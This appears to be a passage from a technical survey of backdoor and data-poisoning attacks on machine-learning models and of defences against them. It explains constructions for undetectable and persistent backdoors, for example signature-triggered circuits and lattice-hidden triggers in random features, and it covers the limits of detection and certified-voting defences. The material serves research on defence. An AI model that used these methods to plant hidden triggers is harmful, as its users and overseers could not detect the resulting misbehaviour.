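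Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no method can detect poisoned data without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made models trained on this data more likely to label them "cat".

The same dataset could also arise without tampering, if cat owners simply like to photograph their pets in hats. A detector that examines only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm. To distinguish the two cases, the user needs outside information, such as a record of where each picture came from or knowledge of how often cats wear hats.

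Some triggers exist without an attacker planting them. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. A search for triggers may therefore find one in a model that nobody has poisoned. An attacker could still exploit it, and changing supplier might not remove the vulnerability.

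Every defence therefore relies on some assumption, even if its designers don't state it. Spectral signatures, for example, assume that poisoned images stand apart in the network's features, and seed selection assumes that most images in each class are clean. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g(k) be the model's average margin in favour of the given label, on examples with the feature, when k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

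s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose 500 training images contain a trigger, and the margin rises from −4 when the model is trained without them to 6 when it is trained on all of them. Each image then adds 0.02 on average. If 500 images of open sky raise the margin only from 3 to 3.5, each adds 0.001 on average, so the trigger is a much stronger feature than open sky.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the unique solution to an optimisation problem if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature that appears in equally many examples. The proof also assumes that a linear formula can predict each model output from the choice of training examples. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so they use an approximation, which the proof does not cover.

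The approximation worked well in eight tests on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 11–76% to 83–85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence did slightly better in six of the tests but much worse in one. The new method also needs an enormous amount of computation, since Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each test. In one test the assumption failed at first, because the random training subsets already contained so many triggered images that adding another made no difference. Smaller subsets solved this, but they had diagnosed the problem using their knowledge of which images were poisoned.

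Same-trigger poisoning could make the assumption false. Khaddaj and colleagues expect a model to respond weakly to the trigger when no training example contains it. With a backdoored encoder, the margin might already be 5 without any poisoned images and rise to 6 with all 500, so each would add only 0.002 on average. A rare breed of dog could easily be a stronger feature, and the method might then discard the dog images and keep the poisoned ones.

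### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A defender might hope to avoid these problems by examining the model instead of the data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that this can fail too. They compare a model h from an honest training procedure with a backdoored model h′. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

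|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]| is negligible

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. In the black-box version, the test can only submit inputs and see outputs. In the white-box version, it can also read all the weights.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A secret key produces a signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but not forge one. The attacker adds a circuit to the network that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the network's output. Otherwise the network behaves exactly as before. A tester without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, and so never sees a different output. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard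 to reverse.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe this attack for finished models, but an attacker could adapt it to an encoder by making the circuit output the embedding of a picture from the target class, much as BadEncoder does for triggered images. However, the encoder would need an extra circuit, which someone inspecting its structure might notice.

The white-box construction hides the backdoor in the weights themselves. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that computes many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)). The vector g and the number b are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the weights that combine the features. The attacker draws each g from a slightly different distribution, so that its product with a secret vector s is very close to n + ½ for some whole number n. Adding s to the input then gives

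cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ cos(2π(g·x + b) + π(2n + 1)) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every feature changes sign, so a score of 0.8 becomes about −0.8 and the classifier gives the opposite answer. To detect the altered distribution, a defender would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker otherwise follows the honest training procedure on honest data. A provider could therefore prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data and still have planted a backdoor through the random numbers. The attack has a weakness, since anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract the two to obtain s.

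The table shows how far these constructions apply to ordinary encoders. It includes a later one that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program to hide how it works. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this as still impractical.

| Construction | What the defender can examine | What the proof assumes | Does it apply to an ordinary trained encoder? |
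|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | Yes, with an added circuit |
| Random Fourier features | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | No |
| Random ReLU network with one hidden layer | All weights and training data | Sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data, is hard | No |
| Obfuscated circuits | All weights | Secure indistinguishability obfuscation | In principle |

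The two random-feature proofs compare the backdoored weights with a known random distribution, so they do not apply to pre-trained encoders. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a pre-trained network. The proofs also cover only networks with one hidden layer, while encoders have many.

Researchers are trying to close this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no test can reveal the backdoor it constructs, however much computing power the defender has. Backdoors without such a guarantee can still be detected, as when DECREE found nearly all the backdoored encoders in its main tests.

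### A proof of persistence, and its limits

An undetectable backdoor need not survive fine-tuning. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore prove a separate result about persistence, which applies to any network that gives a yes-or-no answer. The attacker makes three copies of the network and adds a final unit that outputs the majority answer. Changing any one weight slightly can affect at most one copy, and the other two still outvote it. The output therefore does not change, and for every weight w

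∂(output)/∂w = 0

By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the output is also zero, so gradient descent leaves the whole network unchanged, including any backdoor.

This is of limited use to an attacker because the network cannot learn the user's task either, so anyone who tried to fine-tune it would notice that training had no effect. A user who replaces the last layers with a new head also removes the vote that protects the weights. Weight decay can still shrink the weights.

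The signature backdoor is a more realistic threat. Its checking circuit gives a negative result on every ordinary input, so it may receive no gradient while the rest of the network learns normally, just like a feature that only the trigger activates. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can be made to persist too.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

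A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. One simple way is to average the model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. This can cancel a trigger that is small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger or corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around the triggered input.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by querying the model far from the suspect input. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, and the user wants a prediction at x\*. The method picks two random points on a line through x\*, chosen so that each on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The model is accurate on most inputs, so it is probably accurate at both points, even if the attacker controls its answer at x\*.

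For example, if the points lie at distances 4 and 6 from x\* and the model outputs 11 and 15, the slope is 2 and the value at x\* should be 11 − 4 × 2 = 3. The method doesn't use the model's own output at x\*. It repeats this calculation with other points and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs do no harm. But small errors grow. If the outputs were 11.1 and 14.9, the estimate would be 3.5, so errors of 0.1 would become an error of 0.5. For an input of n numbers, the basic guarantee requires the model's usual error to be 20n times smaller than the error the user will accept. With 100 numbers, that is a factor of 2,000.

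Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove a version for polynomials, where errors grow much faster with the degree. Both versions correct one prediction at a time and need no clean training examples.

A third version produces an entire clean model but needs clean labelled examples. It covers functions of yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of the inputs, and the method requires every weight to be either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees can meet this condition. The method queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights, discards those weights, and estimates new ones from the clean examples.

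The attacker cannot change the list of products without making the model noticeably inaccurate. If τ is 0.3, the theorem requires the suspect model's mean squared error to be at most (0.3 ÷ 6)² = 0.0025. Every weight is then within 0.1 of its true value. Products that belong on the list have a weight of at least 0.2 in the suspect model, and the others have at most 0.1, so the method can tell them apart.

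In all three versions, the result is accurate and essentially the same as one that does not depend on the attacker's choices. The backdoor can come from the encoder, the fine-tuning data or both, because the proofs cover any finished model that is accurate on average. The user can check that accuracy with a small clean test set.

The proofs rely on strong assumptions about the task. The inputs must be evenly distributed over a known set, and the labels must closely follow one of these simple functions. Photographs are not evenly distributed over all possible arrangements of pixels, and nobody has shown that labels such as "tumour" follow such a function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. They also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if the labels have no structure, querying the suspect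 model is no better than collecting new labelled examples. They report that Christiano and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to reach a similar conclusion for defenders who can read the weights.

### Limiting the effect of poisoned data by voting

Another approach makes no assumption about how natural images are distributed, but it protects only against a limited number of poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

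Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker does the most damage by moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. The winner is therefore safe against

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) ÷ 2⌋

additions or removals, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The number t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed order.

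Suppose 250 models vote, with 160 for "cat", 60 for "truck" and 30 for other classes. If 50 votes switch from "cat" to "truck", the two classes tie at 110. The prediction is therefore safe against 50 added or removed images if "cat" wins ties, and against 49 if "truck" does. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part, so the certificate covers 25 or 24 altered images. If the user only wants to know what the vote would have been without the poisoned images, each poisoned image counts as one change.

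The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of changes at which half the test images still have a correct, certified prediction.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 784 | 89.20% | 20 |

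These certificates cover far fewer changes than the attacks described earlier make. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests used 1,250 poisoned images. Even if all the models agreed, k models could tolerate at most k/2 changes, so tolerating 1,250 would require at least 2,500 models, each trained on about 20 images. With 1,000 models, accuracy was already down to 44.52%. Khaddaj and colleagues object that the method relies on features that appear in many examples, while many useful features are rare. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by reusing each example in several models in a structured way.

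### When the certificate protects the attacker

Transfer learning can reduce the accuracy problem, because a head on a good encoder needs few examples. Levine and Feizi trained one encoder on the images without their labels and shared it among all the models. With 250 models on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.65% to 90.33%, and half the test images were certified against 124 changed labels, almost the maximum of 125. Levine and Feizi assume that the images themselves are trustworthy, so this version protects only against changed labels. A poisoned image could affect every model through the shared encoder.

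If the encoder comes from elsewhere and stays frozen, the user's data cannot affect it. The original certificate then applies again, and it covers added and removed images as well as changed labels. But it does not cover the encoder. Suppose the encoder has a backdoor that gives triggered cats the embedding of a truck. Nearly every head that recognises trucks will make the same mistake, and the vote on a triggered cat might be 245 for "truck" and 5 for "cat". The formula correctly certifies the attacker's label, "truck", against at least 119 changes to the fine-tuning data.

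This happens because the certificate compares two votes on the same input, one with the poisoned data and one without. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that protection against backdoors requires the trigger to fail when the training data contain no poison. A poisoned encoder violates this condition.

A user could extend the voting argument by using several encoders. Suppose the 250 heads use five encoders from unrelated publishers, with 50 heads on each. One backdoored encoder can change at most 50 votes. That could turn a vote of 160 to 60 into a tie, but a lead of more than 100 votes would survive, and any remaining lead would still protect against poisoned fine-tuning data. This guarantee assumes that only one encoder is poisoned, which might not hold if several publishers trained on the same contaminated web images.

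If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided each model learns from as few examples as possible. Replacing the vote with another method would then gain little, and stronger certificates would depend mainly on models that need less data. Using a pre-trained encoder is an obvious way to reduce the data they need, but the certificate does not cover the encoder.

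### Certificates for fine-tuned models

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies fine-tuning directly by calculating bounds on how far poisoned data could shift a model's parameters. In one experiment, a retinal scan classifier trained on three classes was fine-tuned to recognise a rarer fourth class, drusen (deposits under the retina). About 600 of the 6,000 images in each batch had to be mislabelled before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original model.

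The guarantee was much weaker for backdoors, where the attacker can also alter the test image. Even with no poisoned training data, a change of 0.009 to the test images reduced the guaranteed accuracy to below 50%. This figure is a lower bound, so actual accuracy under attack may be higher, but it gives a user of a two-class model little reassurance. The experiment also did not test an untrusted encoder, because the researchers had trained the base model themselves and made it resistant to altered images.

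Other certificates cover different kinds of training. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study models that keep learning from human feedback while an attacker can watch the model change and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses triggered attacks specifically.

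For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports certificates for an agent's tool calls when 0.5% of the data is poisoned. Fine-tuning only part of the model made the method faster but weakened the guarantee. A certificate against changes to the fine-tuning data cannot rule out a backdoor in the rest of the model, which still comes from the provider.
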